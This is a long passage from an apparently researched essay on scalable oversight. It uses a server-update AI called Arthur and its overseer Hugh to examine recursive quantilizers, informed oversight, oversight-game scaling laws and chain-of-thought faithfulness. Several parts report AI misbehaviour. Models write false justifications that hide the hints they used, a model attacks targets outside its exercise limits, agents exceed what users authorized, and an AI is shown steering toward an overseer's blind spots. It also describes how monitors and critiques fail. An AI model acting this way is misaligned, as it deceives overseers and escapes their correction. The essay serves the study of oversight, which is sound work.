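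The candidates in *Recursive Quantilizers II* are question-answering systems. Hugh can ask one how likely update 4,512 is to fail. He can also ask it for a safe distribution over question-answering systems, or for a value function that scores them. So the same system can do the work, propose candidates for the next round and judge other candidates.

People supply the first safe distribution and the first value function. The value function may be crude, and Demski imagines one that turns explicit feedback into a number and ignores everything else people say. A quantilizer uses the two to select systems, which gives a new distribution of systems. For the next round, the procedure draws two systems independently from this distribution. One supplies a safe distribution and the other a value function, and a quantilizer uses them to select systems again. The process repeats until another round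 changes nothing. Demski treats this fixed point as an ideal and allows unlimited computing power to reach it. He has no firm proposal for q, which could stay constant or come from a third system.

A selected system's ancestry, traced back through the rounds, forms a tree with two parents at each step. Each system's judge comes from a separate branch and can detect mistakes in its own way. But the branches share their origins, so an error in the first human-supplied distribution or value function can appear in all of them.

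Hugh teaches the systems general knowledge by answering many ordinary questions. He examines the code or network of some systems and labels them "ok" or "bad", using both toy and real examples of bad behaviour. He also labels individual steps in a system's run. Candidates score well in the first round partly by imitating these labels when they evaluate other systems, so Hugh's judgement about one system can spread to systems he never sees.

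Demski wants Arthur to be unable to ignore Hugh but able to conclude that Hugh meant something other than what he said. These aims seem to conflict, so Demski handles them in different rounds. In the first round, Hugh's feedback applies literally. If he labels copying the vendor as bad, candidates that copy get low scores and the first selection drops them. He can also mark down candidates that fail to penalize copying, and candidates that fail to penalize that leniency in others. Systems in later rounds may interpret him less literally. If he says "never touch the payroll server in the last week of the month", a later system may infer that he would still want it to stop a break-in.

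Hugh's feedback controls the starting point, since any change in it changes the first selection and everything after it. But a later system can reinterpret any particular correction, and whether it does so sensibly depends on which systems survived the first round. Demski's conclusion that human feedback always has total control over the result is therefore too strong.

### A version that could be trained

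Nobody can run an unlimited tree, so Demski also describes an approximation, modelled on iterated amplification. The first selection produces A₁. Developers then train a model, D₁, to produce systems like those in A₁ with much less computation, a step known as distillation. To get A₂, they draw two systems from D₁, use one to produce a value function and the other to produce a safe distribution, and quantilize. They distil A₂ into D₂ and repeat. If distillation were perfect, this process would converge to the ideal.

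In iterated amplification, a person decides at every stage how to use the AI copies. Demski thinks this may help safety but may also limit the system's ability, since the person has to be good at splitting up problems. In his scheme, the systems can change how they deliberate, and people can point out faults in human deliberation for the systems to avoid.

Hugh has less control over the process in the approximation. The ideal assumes that all his feedback exists before the first round, but in practice he will watch the intermediate systems and correct them. Demski thinks of training as having two dimensions, the amount of human feedback and the number of rounds. Many rounds with very little feedback would probably produce nonsense. With a moderate amount, the systems might turn out well, or might become very capable and malign. Demski hopes that with enough feedback, further rounds will improve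 the systems' willingness to accept correction along with everything else.

He admits that nobody knows where these regions begin and end. If developers run too many rounds too early, Arthur may stop accepting Hugh's corrections on exactly the matters where it is sure he is wrong. Early in training, Demski would often restart from scratch and include all the feedback from the beginning, because he would not trust a half-trained system to understand a new correction. He would prefer an engineering solution to restarting, such as training a system to seek the result it would have reached if it had started with everything it now knows.

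### What repeated selection does to the risk

Demski's main doubt is about the bound, because one round can raise the chance of catastrophe by a factor of 1/q and his scheme has many rounds.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this matters. Assume that the safe distribution in each new round contains catastrophic systems as often as the previous bound allows. After n rounds the bound is

c/qⁿ.

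With c at one in a million and q at 10%, the bound is one in 100,000 after one round, one in 10,000 after two, and 1 after six. A bound of 1 guarantees nothing, though it doesn't mean catastrophe is certain. Milder selection only delays this. With q at 50%, the bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds. Six selections of the top tenth and twenty of the top half each amount to selecting roughly the top one in a million, and with a base risk of one in a million, that much selection brings the bound to 1.

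The scheme might still be safe if each round made the systems better at recognizing catastrophes, so that the next safe distribution contained fewer of them. Suppose each round also multiplies the base risk by a factor r. The bound after n rounds becomes

c × (r/q)ⁿ,

and it stays level or falls only if r is no larger than q. With q at 10%, every round has to remove at least 90% of the risk. If each round only halves it, the bound grows fivefold per round and reaches 1 after nine rounds instead of six. Halving is enough only when q is 50% or more.

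In a comment on his own post, Demski proposed something close to these last figures. He suggested that each new system should improve on the one before, which he compared to sampling from at most the top 50%, and that each round should perhaps halve the chance of catastrophe, though he hadn't worked out how the risk accumulates. In the simplified calculation, the two proposals together hold the bound at one in a million per round. If every round brings a fresh chance of catastrophe, that is still not quite enough, because the risk could add up to 1% over 10,000 rounds. If each round instead removed three quarters of the risk, the bounds would shrink fast enough that their sum would never exceed one in a million. Demski had hoped for a result like this, but he saw no clear way to show that the systems would improve enough.

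Someone also has to measure r. In Demski's proposal, earlier systems estimate how dangerous later ones are, and he notes that one bad estimate in the chain could itself cause the catastrophe. Hugh can check the mathematics of the bound, but the numbers he would put into it come from systems whose judgement the bound is supposed to make safe.

Demski also doubts that people could supply a safe first distribution. Quantilizers rely on random choices being mostly harmless. Here, randomly choosing a poor value function produces a poor system, which supplies a poor value function or distribution to the next round, and nothing guarantees that later rounds will correct the error. The first distribution must already be good enough for errors to shrink from round to round.

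Good systems may also be too rare among random samples for a quantilizer to select them safely. Suppose one candidate in a billion is competent and has the values Hugh wants, while one in 100 million has different but equally coherent values that its successors would preserve. To find the good candidate, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion. The chance of catastrophe from a random candidate, c, is then ten times q, so the quantilizer's bound on the chance of catastrophe, c/q, is 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

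Demski suggests starting from a decent system and sampling only its close neighbours. People would then only need to assume that few small changes are disastrous. But "close" is hard to define. A neighbour might give the same answers as the original, except that in the next round its value function would score a system with the opposite values highest. A better measure would also compare the answers of each system's successors, and perhaps of their successors. Each added generation makes sampling harder, and it is unclear how many would be enough, so defining distance leads to the same regress.

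### Would five levels do?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed the scheme for his *Alignment Newsletter*, wasn't convinced that correction had to reach every level, and he doubted that people could provide it. He wrote that people thinking at the meta level often overlook things that would be obvious in a concrete case. For example, if Hugh is asked whether Arthur should trust estimators with a good record, Hugh will probably say yes. He may not think of an estimator whose record is good only because every update last year was easy, though he would see the problem at once if he looked at that estimator.

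Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier. He replied that the system should be able to take feedback at any level, but doesn't need it at every level. A lesson such as "do not manipulate the overseer" applies at every level. He also expected lessons to spread between levels, because one compact system has to answer questions at all of them. A change in how it judges estimators will therefore tend to change how it judges the judges of estimators. Hugh's verdict also serves as an example of good judging for the level above. The argument is plausible, but Demski offered no experiment showing that lessons spread this way, or that mistaken lessons would not spread just as well.

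Shah then asked whether Demski would accept a five-level version if people couldn't give feedback at the sixth level. Demski said it would depend on the reason. If people can't hold that many levels in mind, he wants the system to reason as if it had feedback from people with better working memory. He warned that the most natural way to continue the human pattern would be to copy people's incompetence at the higher levels.

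Shah suspected that a good-enough notion of being helpful, or of accepting correction, would be enough at some finite level. He said that just treating feedback as uncertain often helps, and he pointed to a common assumption called Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones. Demski thought that the assumption works for current systems but would eventually mislead more capable ones, because it treats the most frequent choice as the best one. For example, Anthropic's paid testers let the dangerous command through about 86% of the time, so a learner that applied the assumption to that choice alone would conclude that they wanted the command to run.

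Shah also suggested a whitelist. Arthur would act freely only in situations on an approved list and fall back on a safe routine everywhere else, and the list would grow as Hugh gained confidence. Updates to the office printers might be added in the first month, and updates to payroll much later. If the list is too short, Arthur is less useful but not dangerous. Shah would train a classifier to recognize the approved situations, sharing most of its network with Arthur, and then test it hard. The classifier can make mistakes, and because it shares so much of Arthur's network, it may fail in the same situations Arthur does. But its task is much narrower than judging reasoning in general, which should make it easier to test.

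They also disagreed about early mistakes. Shah argued that if the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can lock in a bad way of reading everything that follows, but if it doesn't matter, the system can't consistently get better at reading feedback. Demski proposed putting all feedback in one pool and restarting training whenever Hugh adds to it. In the first round the system reads the whole pool naively, in the next it rereads the pool with its improved understanding, and so on. He conceded that this would be intractable in practice. Shah still did not see how it removed the danger, and they left the point unresolved. Restarting does seem to address the worry about order, because an early correction no longer has priority over a late one. But it doesn't help if the naive first reading is bad enough to select systems that misread the entire pool.

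These points rested on a disagreement about how capable an AI a single method must be able to handle. Shah didn't think developers need a method that works for an AI of any ability. He wanted them to notice when a method stops working, repair it and carry on, provided that the AI can't keep behaving well until it is too late to correct it. Demski worried that developers would misjudge how able their system was. He gave the example of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which could imitate many kinds of people and so probably knew more than any single imitation revealed. Shah expected methods to keep working through large increases in computing power and data, which would leave a wide margin for such misjudgements. His plan suits flaws that appear often and early, but not rare, serious faults such as wiping the payroll.

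Shah preferred another of Demski's arguments, that no robustly safe method could use a powerful way of thinking if no reasoning that people approve of, even after many rounds of improvement, would approve of it. On this view the scheme only has to do as well as human judgement allows, which Shah found more achievable than getting every level right. Demski conceded that schemes like his may need so much competence at judging reasoning before the first round that anyone able to supply it would already know how to make a superhuman AI safe.

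### What stays fixed

In 2021 Jérémy, with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, published a peer review of the original agenda. The reviewers found the problems it describes real and the class of questions worth pursuing. They noted Demski's own doubt that the first design achieves process-level feedback. The language example seemed awkward to them because there is no single ideal of correct English. News reports and novels follow different norms, so a system that excelled at both would be good at many separate tasks rather than close to one standard. This matters for Hugh too, because a good estimate for the payroll server may need different reasoning from one for the printers.

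The review's most useful objections concern the ways of ending the regress. If Arthur learns to translate what Hugh says into what Hugh means, it still needs feedback on the translation, and that feedback is no more trustworthy than the rest. If a single learner covers all levels using principles such as a preference for simplicity, something has to correct how it applies them. This approach also assumes that the levels together contain only a limited amount of useful information. A level that takes feedback about itself does stop the regress, but the outcome depends heavily on where it starts, and two such systems may reach different conclusions about what Hugh wanted. This last objection still applies to the revised design, since Demski requires the first distribution to be good enough already for errors to shrink.

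In a later essay, Demski said he wants a level of oversight that already oversees itself, so that adding another level on top gains nothing. He compared this to infinity in mathematics, where adding one more item to an infinite collection doesn't make it larger. A commenter objected that any such system needs a formal framework to define its fixed point, and that the system can't revise that framework. Demski compared the framework to a programmable computer, whose hardware is rigid but lets the programmer write almost any program.

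In recursive quantilization, the rigid part includes the instruction to rank candidates and draw from the top fraction. Hugh can't correct this instruction through the systems it selects, but it is a few lines of code, and engineers can test whether it samples correctly. Hugh can revise the first safe distribution and the first value function and restart, but each time he has to judge what good reasoning looks like before any system exists that could help him check that judgement.

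## Which decisions can an overseer meaningfully evaluate?

The company learns something from Hugh's approval of an update only if he would have refused a bad one. If he missed as many as Anthropic's paid testers did in the experiment with the planted command, the company would learn almost nothing from his approval.

An overseer will catch most bad changes to an AI's method of choosing actions only if he knows what the AI knows about each proposed change, the change is small enough to inspect, and judging it is easier than producing it.

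Tonight's installation of update 4,512 can meet these conditions. The vendor's notes and test results run to a few pages, and reading them takes far less work than writing the update did. But suppose Arthur noticed last week that the payroll server's disk is wearing out and hasn't mentioned it. Hugh then evaluates the update competently, but on the false assumption that the server is healthy.

The weekend plan for forty servers is harder to inspect. If the order of any two servers might matter, there are 780 pairs to consider, and Hugh will think about a handful. Showing that the plan is bad takes little work, because Hugh only has to find one server that comes back before the database it depends on, whereas Arthur had to get every pair right. But showing that it is good may take Hugh nearly as long as planning the weekend himself.

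### A rule that is short to read

When Hugh approves the 1% rule, he approves everything Arthur will do under it, so the rule is hard to judge even though it is shorter than the notes for any single update. If Arthur's estimate depends on ten yes-or-no facts about an update, such as whether it needs a restart and whether it touches a database, there are 1,024 kinds of update. With twenty such facts, there are over a million. Hugh's approval covers all of them, including kinds the vendor hasn't released yet. Even complete openness from Arthur wouldn't help Hugh judge those, since Arthur hasn't seen them either. Judging such a rule is therefore much harder than writing it, which anyone can do in a minute.

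Hugh can run a trial. If 300 updates go in without a failure, he can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for updates of that sort is below 1%. At 5,000 updates a year, the trial takes about three weeks. The result holds only while later updates resemble the first 300, and the trial doesn't show how much damage the first failure will do.

Some methods are easier to judge than the actions they govern. The rule "Never delete the only copy of a file" applies even to cases nobody has seen, but Hugh doesn't have to imagine them. He can tell from the wording that the worst Arthur can do by following it is to keep too much. Hugh can usually work out the worst case this way when a rule takes options away from Arthur, but not when it relies on Arthur's estimates. He still can't foresee how often the restriction will get in the way, and he relies on Arthur to recognise when a file is the only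 copy.

### Knowing more than the AI and still missing something

Researchers call oversight informed when the overseer knows everything the AI knows that bears on whether an action is good. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, agent A produces an action y, and agent B, the overseer, gives it a reward B(y). The action's true value, by B's own standard, is U(y). B wants A to try to make U(y) large, but A tries to make B(y) large. These two aims are equivalent if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't predict where B's estimate is wrong.

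Suppose Arthur can install one of two updates. Hugh would rate the first 0.8 and the second 0.7. Arthur knows that the first switches off a log Hugh will need, so it expects that update to be worth only 0.3 to him, and the second to be worth 0.7. If Arthur maximizes Hugh's rating, it installs the first. If Arthur couldn't foresee Hugh's errors, it couldn't steer towards them.

Arbital describes the problem as difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the AI. Much of the difficulty arises because the AI made the thing the overseer is judging. If Arthur tidies a log of 100,000 lines and removes one line that it should have kept, Arthur knows which line it was, but Hugh has to notice a gap, and being the better engineer doesn't help him much. Multiplying primes involves the same asymmetry. Anyone can multiply two 300-digit primes on a laptop, but nobody knows a practical way to recover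 them from the product on an ordinary computer.

Sharing all the facts is not enough either, because an overseer who knows more in general can still lack a particular argument that the agent happened to find. Suppose update 4,512, combined with a change of settings from last spring, lets outsiders into the payroll server. Hugh has the documentation for both and would see the danger if he read the two pages side by side. But the company has made 2,000 changes, which gives nearly two million pairs, and he has no reason to look at this one. If Arthur has noticed the connection, Hugh needs to know what Arthur concluded as well as what it read.

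One proposed remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thought process. The article's version on the forum LessWrong, *informed oversight*, grants that B could then use all the information A has, but adds that B would have to understand something about how A's mind is built. The remedy also works only if the visible thoughts are the ones that produced the action. If Hugh can see Arthur's argument but can't follow it, he can either go by Arthur's past record, which amounts to approving a method, or refuse whatever he doesn't understand, which gives up many of the actions that made Arthur useful.

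### What a rating is about

When Hugh misunderstands what Arthur did, his rating still contains information about what he thinks Arthur did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which an AI had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they believed it had grasped the ball. Their feedback would have been accurate if it had.

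The paper describes each run of an AI by features that matter to the evaluator. Let λ(ω) be how strongly feature ω is really present, ε(ω) how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present, and R(ω) how much the evaluator likes it. The true value of the run is

G = Σ λ(ω) R(ω),

and the rating is

G_O = Σ ε(ω) R(ω).

Suppose Hugh values a proper test at 3 and an uninterrupted service at 5. Arthur skips the test and the service stays up, but the report leads Hugh to believe that the test took place, so he rates the outcome 8 when its true value is 5. If the developer takes the 8 at face value, Arthur learns to skip tests. To avoid this, a developer who knows what Hugh believed can treat the 8 as a rating of a tested update with no interruption, and reward that instead.

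This works only if Hugh's ratings reveal how much he values each feature separately. If every update he believes to be tested also carries the vendor's signature, and he rates such updates 3 points higher, he may value the test at 3 points and the signature at nothing, or the other way round. His rating of one update that he believes to be tested but unsigned would show how much he values each. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if, roughly, the evaluator's beliefs about what he is shown vary enough to cover every combination of features that can really occur.

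The developer must also know which features Hugh thinks in and how he forms his beliefs, and nobody fully knows either. The paper relaxes this condition by requiring only a model flexible enough to include Hugh's true beliefs as one possibility, and suggests building it from large AI models. This work is theoretical and has not been tested on real evaluators. The correction is even harder when Hugh rates a method. When he approves the 1% rule, he is rating the updates he imagines, and there are no real updates to compare them with until the rule has run for a while.

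Developers of coding agents face a practical version of the same difficulty when they try to work out what a user's "yes" referred to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of the company's automated check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. The check let through 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a set of proposed code changes as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the request didn't mention. In other cases, it treated a user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the next one.

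### Help from earlier Arthurs

Christiano's bootstrapping proposal is meant to help Hugh, the overseer, evaluate actions he couldn't evaluate alone. Its central idea is that a weak overseer with plenty of time can judge a slightly smarter agent, here called Arthur. Christiano defines Hugh's rating of an action as what Hugh would say if Arthur asked him about the action instead of taking it. Hugh can consult Arthur while he considers his answer. Arthur's advice is also an action chosen for Hugh's approval, so Hugh can consult Arthur again to rate the advice.

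The definition covers this whole series before Arthur does anything, so nobody has to run through it. The company can approximate the series by asking Hugh about a random fraction of Arthur's actions and training a model on his replies. At first Arthur is too poorly trained to be much use as an adviser, but it improves as the replies accumulate, so Hugh gets better advice for his later replies.

Hugh can't inspect all 2,000 old changes, but he could ask Arthur for the ten most likely to clash with update 4,512 and read only those. This would take him an hour, and it would work only if the dangerous change is among the ten.

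Every round depends on several assumptions of this kind. Hugh's extra time and the current Arthur's advice have to make up for the next Arthur's greater ability. The advice has to be sound where the next Arthur might go wrong, even though the current Arthur is similar to it and may make the same mistakes. The trained model has to predict Hugh's ratings correctly for actions he was never asked to rate. The next Arthur also has to be only slightly more capable than the current one, which developers don't fully control, since a new training run can improve a system more than they expected.

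Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap in ability. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, the Houdini. They described skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the chance that the Guard wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)),

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings in that game. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one time in eleven. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, and from these estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

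| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The 51.7% estimate for Debate is close to no oversight, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. These estimates already include bootstrapping, in which a Guard oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for the next. Engels and colleagues choose the number of steps that gives the best result. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

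Under this formula, bootstrapping helps only if judging is easier than evading judgement for players of equal ability, and even then a long chain can do worse than a short one. Assume that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. If the game is even, so that equally able players each win half the time, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so adding an intermediate overseer lowers the overall chance of success to about 6%. If the Guard instead has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, the whole chain succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two, and 52% with four.

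Whether judging was easier varied by game. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with general ability, while Houdinis hardly did. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more, but mostly because more capable ones more often wrote a hidden fault that worked. Working faults from stronger models were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

These experiments used models from early 2025 or earlier, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to. The researchers also measured each step separately, so their estimates leave out any flaw that one Guard passes on to the next.

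### Is it easier to judge a judgement?

If judging an answer is easier than producing one, judging a critique might be easier than writing it, and so on for critiques of critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) with 32 graduates, most of them experienced in labelling data. The questions were multiple-choice, 64 for each of five tasks, and came mainly from Chinese examinations in English, Chinese, mathematics and reasoning. One person answered a question and explained the answer. At the next level, a person read two such answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. A third person read both answers and two critiques, then also wrote a critique and gave an answer.

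Accuracy rose with each level of critique in all five tasks. In mathematics, it was 66% for the answers, 83% for the critiques and 91% for the critiques of critiques. Time per question mostly stayed about the same or fell, and people became more confident.

But more people had worked on each question by the higher levels, which would raise accuracy anyway. Wen and colleagues therefore compared methods at equal effort. A critique of critiques takes five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final judgement. The same effort could instead produce two answers and three critiques, with the majority of the critiques deciding. Compared with that vote, the extra level raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in mathematics, 2.6 in figure puzzles, 1 in the civil service questions, 0.2 in English and 0 in Chinese. The average gain is about 1.6 points, or one question in 64. The researchers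 also tried a third level in English and mathematics, and it beat the best equal-effort vote by roughly two questions in each. These results support the claim that people can go on judging usefully at higher levels, but they are weak evidence that a higher level is a better use of people's time than another opinion at the same level.

The researchers then had the same people judge AI answers to harder questions. Working alone, people got 44% in mathematics and 34% in English reading, while the larger of two Qwen2.5 models got 63% and 66%. People who read two of that model's answers got 69% and 67%. When they also read two of its critiques, they got 70% and 64%, and with a further level of critiques they got 66% and 72%. Across both models, people did better than the AI outputs from the level below in ten of twelve comparisons, so they were adding something to what they read. But the further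 level of critiques lowered their accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and subject. In one of these, English reading with the smaller model, accuracy fell by 3 points while confidence rose slightly.

For informed oversight, the choice of questions matters more than any of these figures. The researchers left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. Hugh would most need help with the second group, because every answer he could compare would be wrong. The researchers' tests with AI judges give some idea of what happens in that case. When both inputs were wrong, Gemma 2 9B found the right answer 13.6% of the time at the first level of critique, 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. Qwen2.5 14B stayed below 2% throughout. With one right and one wrong input, the two models were correct between 42% and 56% of the time. Both are small models from 2024, and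 current ones may do considerably better. But a judge who relies on the critiques overlooks whatever all of them missed, which explains the drop from level to level.

Shah's point that people overlook things at the meta level is consistent with the human results, because "a level up" means something different in each case. A person who reads a critique of critiques still has the examination question in front of them. In the server example, this is like Hugh reading two engineers' reviews of update 4,512 before he decides on it. He is still approving an action, but with better preparation. When he approves the 1% rule, he has no particular update in front of him. Shah worries about this second situation, which the experiments did not test.

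### What people do with permission prompts

Most evidence on approval outside the laboratory comes from coding agents. Users approved 97% of prompts, and Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 93% when describing how it built the automated check. Anthropic also found that 62% of users have at some point turned off prompts entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In mid-2026, the share of users with a standing rule for commands was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

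People move towards these permissions gradually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default at the time, so some of the rise may reflect people finding a setting they already wanted.

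The same users interrupt more as they gain experience. Newcomers stop Claude in about 5% of turns (stretches of work between two stops), and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit a rise of 4 percentage points. The rate could also rise without anyone paying closer attention if experienced users set longer tasks, because each turn would contain more work to interrupt.

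People also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If those shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about three turns out of a hundred.

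Oversight also seems to decrease as tasks become more complex. In agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. The company can't see everything its customers do, so its data may miss some human reviews.

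None of these rates measures how good people's approvals or interruptions are. Measuring that requires knowing which requests were bad, as in the experiment with the planted command. In that experiment, the automated check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check had let through, so human review added almost nothing to the automated check.

Anthropic also reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The AI took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model did the grading, and users chose their own mode, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that a person who clicks "approve" on every step has evaluated every step.

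There is less evidence about how well people evaluate plans and rules. Users reject plans far more often than single steps, but Anthropic reports no test in which it planted a bad plan to see whether users noticed. It also doesn't report how often a standing rule led to harm its author hadn't foreseen, which we would need to know to judge how well people approve methods.

### Asking only about what matters

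If people can judge only a few things well, the obvious response is to ask them less often. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a version of this in a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. He was considering a future in which AIs outperform people at nearly all jobs and companies have strong reasons to let them run things. Under his proposal, which he calls a leash, an AI must ask a human before it takes any consequential action, and it enforces this limit on itself.

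To evaluate a decision meaningfully, the overseer has to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK". The AI may therefore have to teach them the background and even quiz them on it. For update 4,512, Arthur might explain what last spring's settings change did, then ask Hugh what would happen to the payroll server if that change and the update were both active. The aim is to give the overseer the AI's knowledge, but a quiz can test only what Arthur thought to teach. If Arthur has left out the worn disk, Hugh can get full marks and still misunderstand the situation.

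Schulman called the idea deeply flawed in its own ways. He thought the most serious flaw was that regulators would come under pressure to use it to stop AIs from doing work they should be able to do, and he compared this to the New York subway, which still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. He also expected heavy pressure to remove the leash because it slows things down. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* similarly says that agents that wait for review of potentially catastrophic actions may become substantially less efficient if the reviewer is slow. If Arthur asks at midnight and Hugh passes the quiz at ten the next morning, an attacker has ten hours to exploit the flaw that the update repairs.

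Somebody also has to define "consequential". Schulman's examples are a transaction above a certain value and an action that significantly affects a person, such as firing them. A list like this is a standing rule and, like other standing rules, fails in cases its writers didn't imagine. The three payroll requests were to copy records to a test machine, let in an engineer and delete old logs, and none of them would look consequential on such a list.

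Hugh, the overseer, can't decide case by case which of Arthur's actions to review, because he would have to look at every action first. If Arthur, the AI, decides when to ask for review, nobody reviews the decisions not to ask, and those decisions rely on the same judgement that oversight is meant to check. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the timing of oversight as a game between a person and an AI, and proves that minimal oversight is compatible with safety guarantees under certain structural conditions. Someone would still have to establish that Hugh and Arthur meet those conditions.

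Current agents already decide when to ask for human input. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stops more often than people interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), while 11% of stops are for approval or confirmation. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. If an agent asks only when it is unsure, the overseer won't be asked about decisions where the agent is confident but wrong.

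A definition based on whether an action can be undone might be easier to apply than one based on importance. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service appeared irreversible. At that rate, about 40 of Arthur's 5,000 updates a year would be irreversible, and reviewing each for an hour would take Hugh about one working week. However, Claude classified the actions, and for privacy reasons Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand.

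## Is the method the overseer approves the one the AI follows?

When Hugh approves the 1% rule, he approves a description of Arthur's method. If an engineer had programmed the rule, Hugh could find the line of code that compares an estimate with 1%. But nobody wrote down the method a trained neural network follows, so Hugh has no such line to check and must rely on the description. If the description is wrong, he has approved a method Arthur doesn't follow.

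### Four descriptions and what would make them false

The simplest description is a plan that Arthur states before it starts. If Arthur writes that it will move the traffic off a server, install the update and then run a test, the overseer can check the logs to see whether it did. But a plan also gives reasons. Arthur may write that it chose Saturday because traffic is light, when in fact it would have chosen any day the vendor suggested. The overseer can't detect this false reason from the logs, because Arthur can still carry out every step as written.

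Hugh may also see a chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. This text misdescribes Arthur's method if Arthur would have given the same answer whatever the text contained, or if something the text leaves out changed the answer.

A rule document, such as a policy that developers train a model to follow, records what they wanted. It doesn't describe how the network chooses its answers if training produced a different habit that gave the same answers in the training cases. A model can also mention a rule and then break it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw this when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on simulated hacking exercises. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra considered the limits of the exercise in every run in a group that AISI picked as likely to go wrong, but still often attacked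 targets outside those limits. It went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Finally, a researcher may study the network and report that a pattern of activity inside it represents the risk of failure. If the researcher is right, strengthening the pattern should raise Arthur's estimate. The claim is wrong if the estimate doesn't change, and incomplete if the pattern also responds to something else, such as the length of the vendor's notes.

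### Planting a hint

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. They usually can't tell what caused an answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

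This kind of test is older than today's reasoning models. *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts early experiments in which the worked examples in a prompt put the correct answer in a predictable position. Models picked up the pattern but never mentioned it. A later comparison found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

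In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave such hints to two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of disclosing that they had used the hints. A false justification is worse for an overseer than not mentioning the hint, because it gives him a reason to approve.

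Suppose Hugh thinks there is a 50% chance that Arthur uses past complaints in its estimates. He reads one chain of thought and finds no mention of them. If Arthur mentions a factor it uses 25% of the time, and never mentions one it doesn't use, that chance falls only to about 43%. After ten chains of thought with no mention of complaints, it would fall to about 5%, provided that Arthur, if it uses complaints, has an independent 25% chance of mentioning them each time. But 25% is an average over different hints and questions. If Arthur never mentions this particular factor, Hugh can't find out whether Arthur uses it by reading chains of thought, however many he reads.

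Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. They gave models the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option the model had not chosen, and looked only at cases where the model switched to it. The model can look for arguments for the professor's option, write them down and use them to reach its answer, all without mentioning the hint. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the proportion may be different in larger ones.

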